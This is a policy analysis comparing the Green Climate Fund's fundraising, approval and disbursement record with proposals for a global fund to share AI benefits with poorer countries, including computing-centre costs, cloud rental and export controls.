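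Under the Windfall Clause, AI companies promise to give away a share of any extremely large profits they make later. Such a promise is easiest to obtain while those profits still look remote, but a fund could not budget for the money. If a company promised 1% of its annual profits above $100 billion, it would owe $1 billion on profits of $200 billion but nothing on profits of $90 billion. A country that needs trained staff and a data centre now cannot wait to see whether the profits arrive. The clause would make more sense as a source of money for a later, larger fund, when AI companies might be rich enough for sharing their profits to matter a great deal.

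Governments could also hold shares in AI companies and pass on some of the returns. A holding of $100 billion that paid a 1% dividend would yield $1 billion a year. Someone would first have to buy the shares or persuade companies to give them up. Governments that owned shares would also face pressure to spend the returns at home. If the fund itself held the shares, it would profit when recipients bought from those companies.

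The Oxford paper recommends replenishments every three to five years and 12 months of reserves. The GCF's experience in 2022 supports the idea of a reserve, which would have kept it funded until contributors paid. The advice suits the Global Fund for AI less well. If that fund spent $3 billion over two to four years, a 12-month reserve would tie up $750 million to $1.5 billion, a quarter to half of the total, until the final year. With such a short lifetime, it might also have only one fundraising round. National budgets also limit how long a round can be. The United Kingdom now sets its climate finance for three years instead of five, to match its spending review.

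A fund opening soon would have to rely mainly on government grants, perhaps using bonds to make the grant money available earlier. It should count only signed contributions when deciding how many countries to support, and check when each payment is due.

### Why anyone would pay

The climate convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement both oblige developed countries to provide climate finance. The argument behind this duty is that these countries bear responsibility because they produced a large share of the greenhouse gases now warming the planet.

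AI producers have no such duty, and the argument from responsibility is harder to make against them. Emissions from Germany damage farms in Kenya, but training a model in California does not directly make Kenya poorer, though it might do so indirectly if AI replaced workers in Kenyan call centres. Kenyans could also claim a share because companies train their models on text from all over the world. Both claims are serious, but there is no equivalent of a national emissions inventory to show who owes how much.

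The legal duty has not guaranteed the GCF's income, however. It is collective and sets no sum for any one country. The United States cancelled its pledges despite the duty, and the United Kingdom is cutting its contribution while still bound by it. The treaties do give developing countries a standing claim to demand money as something owed. Governments also negotiate collective targets under the treaties (currently at least $300 billion a year by 2035), and the United Kingdom must report what it has paid. An AI fund would have no such claim to rely on after a bad fundraising round.

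Even donors with a legal duty to provide climate finance justify it at home by appealing to self-interest. In their introduction to the UK Government's strategy, ministers say that climate finance "is not charity" but an investment in national security and prosperity. The strategy promises new export markets and commercial opportunities for British firms, and lists AI among the expertise they could sell. So raising money for climate and for AI does differ, but less than the treaties suggest.

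Supporters of AI benefit sharing offer three main reasons to pay for it. The first is that AI could help poor countries develop by improving farming, health care and schools. This might persuade governments that already give aid, but they would want to know why they should spend the money on AI rather than on vaccines.

Some governments that would not give out of duty might give out of commercial interest. A country whose first data centre runs on one company's chips, and whose engineers learned on that company's software, will probably keep buying from it. But a government with this motive has little reason to pay into a shared fund, which might spend the money on a rival's products. It would do better to give the equipment directly and choose the supplier itself. The United States and China are therefore more likely to run competing programmes than to finance a joint one.

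The remaining reason is safety. Accidents and misuse can cross borders, so AI producers benefit when other countries can test models, report incidents and apply compatible rules. A fund would give those countries something in return for cooperating. This is the closest parallel to paying for emission cuts abroad, because the contributor shares in the benefit. Producers have more to gain from cooperation with India or Brazil than with the tier 0 countries that Guterres put first, so safety is a weaker reason to help the tier 0 countries. Regulators in these countries could still help to catch criminals who use AI from their territory, but they would need training and staff more than data centres.

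### When a contribution becomes leverage

A government that contributes in order to win customers or allies has a reason to use the fund to keep them. It could insist that recipients buy from its own companies, adopt its rules for AI or refuse a rival's equipment. It would have more leverage if it donated technology instead of money, because a company can cut off access to a model or a cloud account overnight, while a contributor cannot easily take back a grant that a health ministry has spent. If the ministry has moved its patient records onto the donated account, losing access may leave it worse off than if it had never accepted the donation.

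Recipients can refuse a first offer, and it is reasonable to say that an offer which leaves them better off is not coercion. That argument is less convincing three years later, when the ministry depends on the service and the contributor attaches new conditions to renewal. The content of the conditions also matters. Requiring a hospital to test a model before using it on patients protects the people the fund is supposed to help, while requiring the country to exclude a Chinese or American supplier mostly serves the contributor.

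The GCF limits this kind of pressure by pooling contributions and refusing to let donors earmark them. No donor can withdraw its money from a particular project in Kenya, because contributions are not assigned to individual projects. Donors regain influence at each replenishment, as when they insisted on seeing the strategic plan before pledging for 2024–2027. But that influence applies to the fund as a whole, which makes it harder to punish a single country.

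An AI fund could adopt the same rule for cash. For donated computing time and models, it would need contracts that bind the provider until each project ends, and a budget for moving recipients to another supplier if the provider withdraws. These protections would discourage some contributors, particularly those that wanted influence in return. The fund might then raise closer to $1 billion than $3 billion, but recipients could plan on keeping what the fund paid for.

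## Getting the money to recipients

By 30 April 2026 the GCF's board had approved $20.2 billion for 352 projects, but the fund had disbursed only $6.6 billion, about a third (Green Climate Fund, *Status of the GCF resources, portfolio and pipeline*, 2026). An AI fund would spend much of its money on equipment and services that quickly become outdated, so similar delays would do it more harm.

### From first idea to first payment

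Suppose a national development bank in Zambia wants GCF money for irrigation on small farms. To apply for accreditation, it first needs the support of Zambia's national designated authority. By January 2026, 148 of the 155 eligible countries had appointed such an authority.

The secretariat and a panel of specialists then check the bank's financial controls and its safeguards against social and environmental harm. The GCF now takes applications in two windows a year and promises to finish each review within nine months. For the first 83 applicants, the nine months began on 6 May 2026, so the first reviews are due in February 2027. In April 2026, 51 entities that the board had already accredited still had conditions to meet before they could submit a proposal to it.

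Next the bank sends the secretariat a concept note, a short outline of the project. If the response is favourable, the bank develops a full proposal with feasibility studies and a budget. It can request up to $1.5 million in support to prepare the proposal. The no-objection letter and the reviews by the secretariat and the technical panel follow.

The secretariat aims to have proposals ready for the board within nine months. According to the Green Climate Fund's *Report on the activities of the Secretariat* (2026), partners submitted 31 new proposals between January 2025 and April 2026. Nine met the target, 20 were still on track and two were slightly late. But the nine months cover only the GCF's own work on the concept note and the finished proposal, not the time the partner spends writing the proposal in between, which could easily be the longest stage for an institution doing it for the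 first time.

The board met three times in 2026, in March, at the end of June and in October. A proposal that just misses an October meeting can wait five months for the next one.

Climate Funds Update reports that 70% of the projects approved in 2025 had a signed legal agreement in less than six months. Some agreements are signed much faster, such as the ten that the fund and its partners signed on 29 October 2026 on the sidelines of the meeting that approved the projects, according to the Green Climate Fund's *GCF advances 10 newly approved climate projects towards implementation* (2026).

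The first payment comes once the bank has met the agreement's conditions. The bank then reports every year on spending and results, and evaluators assess the project midway and at the end.

If each stage ran on schedule, the Zambian bank would spend nine months on accreditation, nine on the GCF's project reviews and up to six on the legal agreement. That is up to two years, not including the time spent writing the proposal or waiting for application windows, board meetings and the first payment. An entity that was already accredited would save nine months.

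### What the fund has approved and paid

The table shows how much the board approved and the fund disbursed each year. Most figures through 2025 are approximate because they are differences between the rounded running totals that Climate Funds Update publishes.

| Year | Approved | Disbursed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.9 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 2022 | $1.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 2023 | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
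| 2024 | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2025 | $3.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2026 | $3.2 billion (to October) | $0.3 billion (to April) |

*Green Climate Fund approves record near $2 billion funding* (Jessop, 2026) reports that the board approved $1.97 billion for 21 projects in October 2026, and describes the year's $3.2 billion total as a record. The $1.97 billion was a record for a single meeting, but the year's total is roughly level with 2025's $3.26 billion.

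For 2026 the GCF planned to approve $2.7 billion to $3 billion and to disburse $1.07 billion to $1.19 billion. Part of this gap is normal. If the irrigation project costs $60 million and lasts six years, the board approves the whole sum at once, but the bank receives about $10 million a year. A new fund that approved $3 billion of such projects every year would pay out $500 million in its first year and reach $3 billion a year only in its sixth.

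Long projects explain only part of it. If the GCF had paid for every project in ten equal yearly instalments, starting the year after approval, it would be disbursing about $1.9 billion in 2026. Its target for that year is little more than half that amount, so late starts and slow spending probably account for much of the rest.

The secretariat acknowledges that disbursements have fallen short of its projections. It attributes much of the shortfall to causes that neither it nor the accredited entities control, such as political instability and slow approvals by governments and central banks. Accredited entities have also had trouble with procurement and staffing. The secretariat still accepts that the GCF needs to check that projects are ready to start before the board approves them, and to set more realistic payment schedules.

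Direct access entities, the recipient countries' own institutions, make up two-thirds of the accredited network (113 of 168). By April 2026, the Fund had approved $4.2 billion for them, or 21% of all approved funding. The amount has grown by nearly half since 2023, but the share is still 21%. Five international organisations account for more than a third of all approved funding: the Asian Development Bank, the UN Development Programme, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the World Bank and the Food and Agriculture Organization.

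The GCF has been better at directing money to poor countries than at working through their institutions. By the end of 2025 it had allotted the least developed countries $5.6 billion, or 29% of approvals. Together with small island states and other African countries, they have about 65% of the adaptation money, measured by the value of the subsidy in each grant or loan. The GCF's minimum is 50%. Failing to work through recipients' institutions would be more serious in an AI fund, since building up those institutions is a large part of its purpose.

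### What the reforms have changed

New accreditation rules took effect on 31 October 2025. Applicants previously had to show at the outset that they met all of the GCF's standards, sign a master agreement and reapply after five years. The GCF now checks only some of the standards at accreditation and the rest when the entity proposes a project. A certificate replaces the master agreement, and entities no longer have to reapply.

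Since 2023, an organisation has also been able to bring a single project to the board without accreditation. The GCF intended this route to favour institutions in developing countries. The board had approved 12 such projects by April 2026, but only three came from national or regional applicants based in a developing country.

In an interview carried by Terra Daily in October 2025, the GCF's executive director, Mafalda Duarte, attributed that year's record approvals to cuts in red tape. Approvals are a poor test of this claim because they also depend on how much money the board has available to commit, as the 2022 slump showed. The faster signing of legal agreements is better evidence. The nine-month target also looks promising, though most of the proposals counted towards it were unfinished.

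Disbursements have not yet increased. The fund paid out no more in 2025 than in 2024, and in the first four months of 2026 it disbursed $325 million, between 27% and 30% of the year's target. Disbursements may rise as projects with quickly signed agreements begin to spend.

Outside observers have found it harder to follow the fund's progress. The GCF Observer Network's *Intervention on Status of the GCF resources, portfolio, and pipeline* (2026) complains that the secretariat merged several detailed reports into one that is less useful and cannot be compared with earlier years.

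People also disagree about whether accreditation was the right thing to fix. Climate Funds Update notes that fewer than half of the accredited entities have ever had a GCF project, and that sceptics doubted the new rules would help existing direct access entities develop more projects. The GCF now offers each direct access entity up to $1 million over four years for staff training and project development, which seems a more direct remedy. It had approved seven requests for this support by April 2026.

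The simpler rules also removed a safeguard when they ended the renewal of accreditation. To renew, entities previously had to show that their whole portfolio, including projects without GCF money, was moving away from fossil fuels.

### How the AI proposals would pay out

Guterres's 2025 report proposes a fund that would start with tier 0 countries, tie payments to milestones and run for a limited time. The report suggests modelling it on the UN's multi-partner trust fund, which usually passes money to UN agencies under standard agreements. This would avoid most of the time the GCF spends on accreditation, but the fund would also rely on international organisations, as the GCF does, and probably more heavily.

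Payment by results can be quick. The GCF has 11 projects that reward countries for reducing deforestation, and it has paid eight of them in full. Only 45 of its other 325 projects had been paid in full by the end of 2025, although many of the 325 are recent. The forest payments reward reductions already achieved, so governments had to find the money for the work first. A tier 0 country could not build a computing facility on that basis. It would need a large advance, though the last part of the grant could perhaps depend on whether the facility worked.

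The time limit is hard to reconcile with the choice of recipients. Tier 0 countries have the fewest people who can write proposals and manage contracts, so they are likely to be the slowest to start. Under the GCF's procedure, the first payments could take two years. At that pace, a two-year fund would close before the work began, and a four-year fund would have only two years left. The UN's plan would need a much shorter approval process, or a closing date that applied only to new grants, so that existing projects could finish.

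The Oxford paper's national investment cases resemble the GCF's country programmes, in which governments set out their priorities for the fund. Only 51 countries had finalised a programme by the end of 2025, a decade after the GCF approved its first projects. Countries can apply for GCF funding without one. If an AI fund required an investment case first, countries without an AI strategy would wait the longest.

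A fund that committed one year's money at a time, using the 12-month instalments and annual reviews that Velasco and colleagues propose, would leave less cash unused than the GCF has. The GCF has traditionally reserved the full cost of each project on approval, even if some payments are years away. In March 2026 it held $12.1 billion in cash and $5.3 billion in promissory notes, yet had only about $1.4 billion available for new commitments. The secretariat concedes that full reservation left a large amount of cash unused, and in June 2026 it presented the board with a method that takes account of when payments are due.

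The drawback is that the country must apply for a new decision every year. If each review took nine months, the country would have to apply for its second instalment three months after receiving the first, when it had almost no results to report. Engineers may also be reluctant to leave secure jobs for a post with one year of funding. Annual instalments suit training courses and cloud subscriptions better than buildings, for which the fund would have to commit the full construction cost at the start.

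### A computing centre that arrives late

Suppose a tier 0 country asks for a $10 million computing centre to adapt small AI models to its languages. Its partner needs 12 months to write the full proposal and another 12 to buy and install the equipment. With the GCF's nine months of review and six months for the legal agreement, the centre opens 39 months after the concept note. If the partner needs accreditation first, the total is 48 months.

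The faster hardware improves, the more dated the equipment would be. The table shows how much more computing power the same money would buy on opening day than at the start, under two assumed rates of improvement.

| Computing power per dollar doubles every | After 39 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| Three years | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |

The country suffers the full loss only if it names the equipment in its first application and then buys exactly that. If it chose the servers after signing the legal agreement, they would be at most a year old on opening day, and a new purchase would buy only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much. The board should therefore approve a purpose and a budget, and let the country choose the chips when it orders them. Under the GCF's rules, major changes to an approved project go back to the board. Requests to change projects rose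 from 36 in 2021 to 115 in 2023, mainly because of the pandemic and inflation. Frequent changes in technology would probably lead to more requests.

Older servers can still do useful work, such as running a small model that answers farmers' questions, though their chips generally use more electricity than newer ones for the same task.

The country could instead spend $2 million a year for five years on cloud computing, which means renting time on a company's servers over the internet. This comparison assumes that renting initially costs twice as much as owning for the same amount of computing, and that rental prices fall as fast as hardware improves. If the cloud budget buys one unit of computing in the first year, the centre supplies two units every year, or ten over five years. Over the same period, the cloud budget buys about 11 units if hardware performance doubles every two years, or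 about eight if it doubles every three.

Neither option, then, is clearly cheaper. With the cloud, the country can start work soon after signing, without a year of construction. The country also pays only for what it uses, whereas a centre that stands idle half the time supplies five units instead of ten. A country with little experience of AI is quite likely to overestimate its early needs.

Owning has other advantages. The country keeps the centre when the grant runs out, while cloud access ends unless the government starts paying for it, often in dollars. Local servers can also keep sensitive health records inside the country and give engineers practice in running them. The choice also depends on whether a country has reliable electricity for a centre and a good enough internet connection for the cloud. For most tier 0 countries it would make sense to rent first and build only when steady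 demand justifies it, preferably with neighbours who can share the cost.

### Sharing computing power and models instead of cash

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so a fund that distributes them may need an American export licence, depending on the chip and the destination. American officials could therefore delay or stop a project that the fund's board had approved, even if the United States neither contributed to the fund nor had a seat on its board. Renting computing power abroad avoids shipping the chips, but the provider must still obey sanctions and any limits on whom it may serve.

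Governments have security reasons for such controls. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing some AI resources could speed the international spread of dangerous capabilities. Servers used to adapt a farming model could also be used to remove the safeguards from an openly released model or to help run cyberattacks.

This objection is weak against the $10 million centre, which would be far too small to train a leading model. Criminals can also already download open models and rent servers elsewhere. The objection is stronger if a fund offers large computing clusters, or access to advanced models that their developers restrict because of what the models can do.

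For small projects, the more likely danger is that the recipient government itself misuses the equipment. A ministry could use a centre meant for health research to search citizens' messages. The GCF's no-objection letter would not prevent this, because it comes from the same government. The fund would need to set its own conditions on use and have someone outside the ministry check that they are met.

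The risks also depend on what the fund gives. If people use a model through a company's service, the company can monitor requests and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. If they download the model instead, no one can take it back. Physical servers are also hard to recover, though a supplier can withhold repairs and software updates.

The control that reassures contributors therefore also makes recipients dependent. One compromise is to use hosted models but require each project to keep a tested, openly released model as a backup. The backup might perform less well, but it could keep a clinic working if the supplier withdrew. The fund would have to pay for the testing and for enough local or rented computing power to run the backup.

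The GCF's vetting would help with some of this. The GCF screens applicants for sanctions, money laundering and terrorist financing, and limits the environmental and social risk of the projects each may run. Only 16% of direct access entities may run high-risk projects. An AI fund could also grade its partners by risk, since a university that records speech in a minority language needs fewer checks than a company that runs servers for several ministries. The fund could accept GCF accreditation as evidence of sound financial management, so that accredited organisations would not have to repeat those checks.

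But the GCF designed its checks for climate projects, and they do not establish whether an organisation can secure a data centre, control who uses it or recognise misuse. The GCF also relies heavily on entities to report on themselves. Their self-assessments for 2025 were due at the end of February 2026, and about a fifth were still missing two months later. That delay may be tolerable for an irrigation scheme, but an AI fund that shares computing power would need access to usage records and the right to inspect the site, and would have to agree both with the recipient before the servers were switched on.
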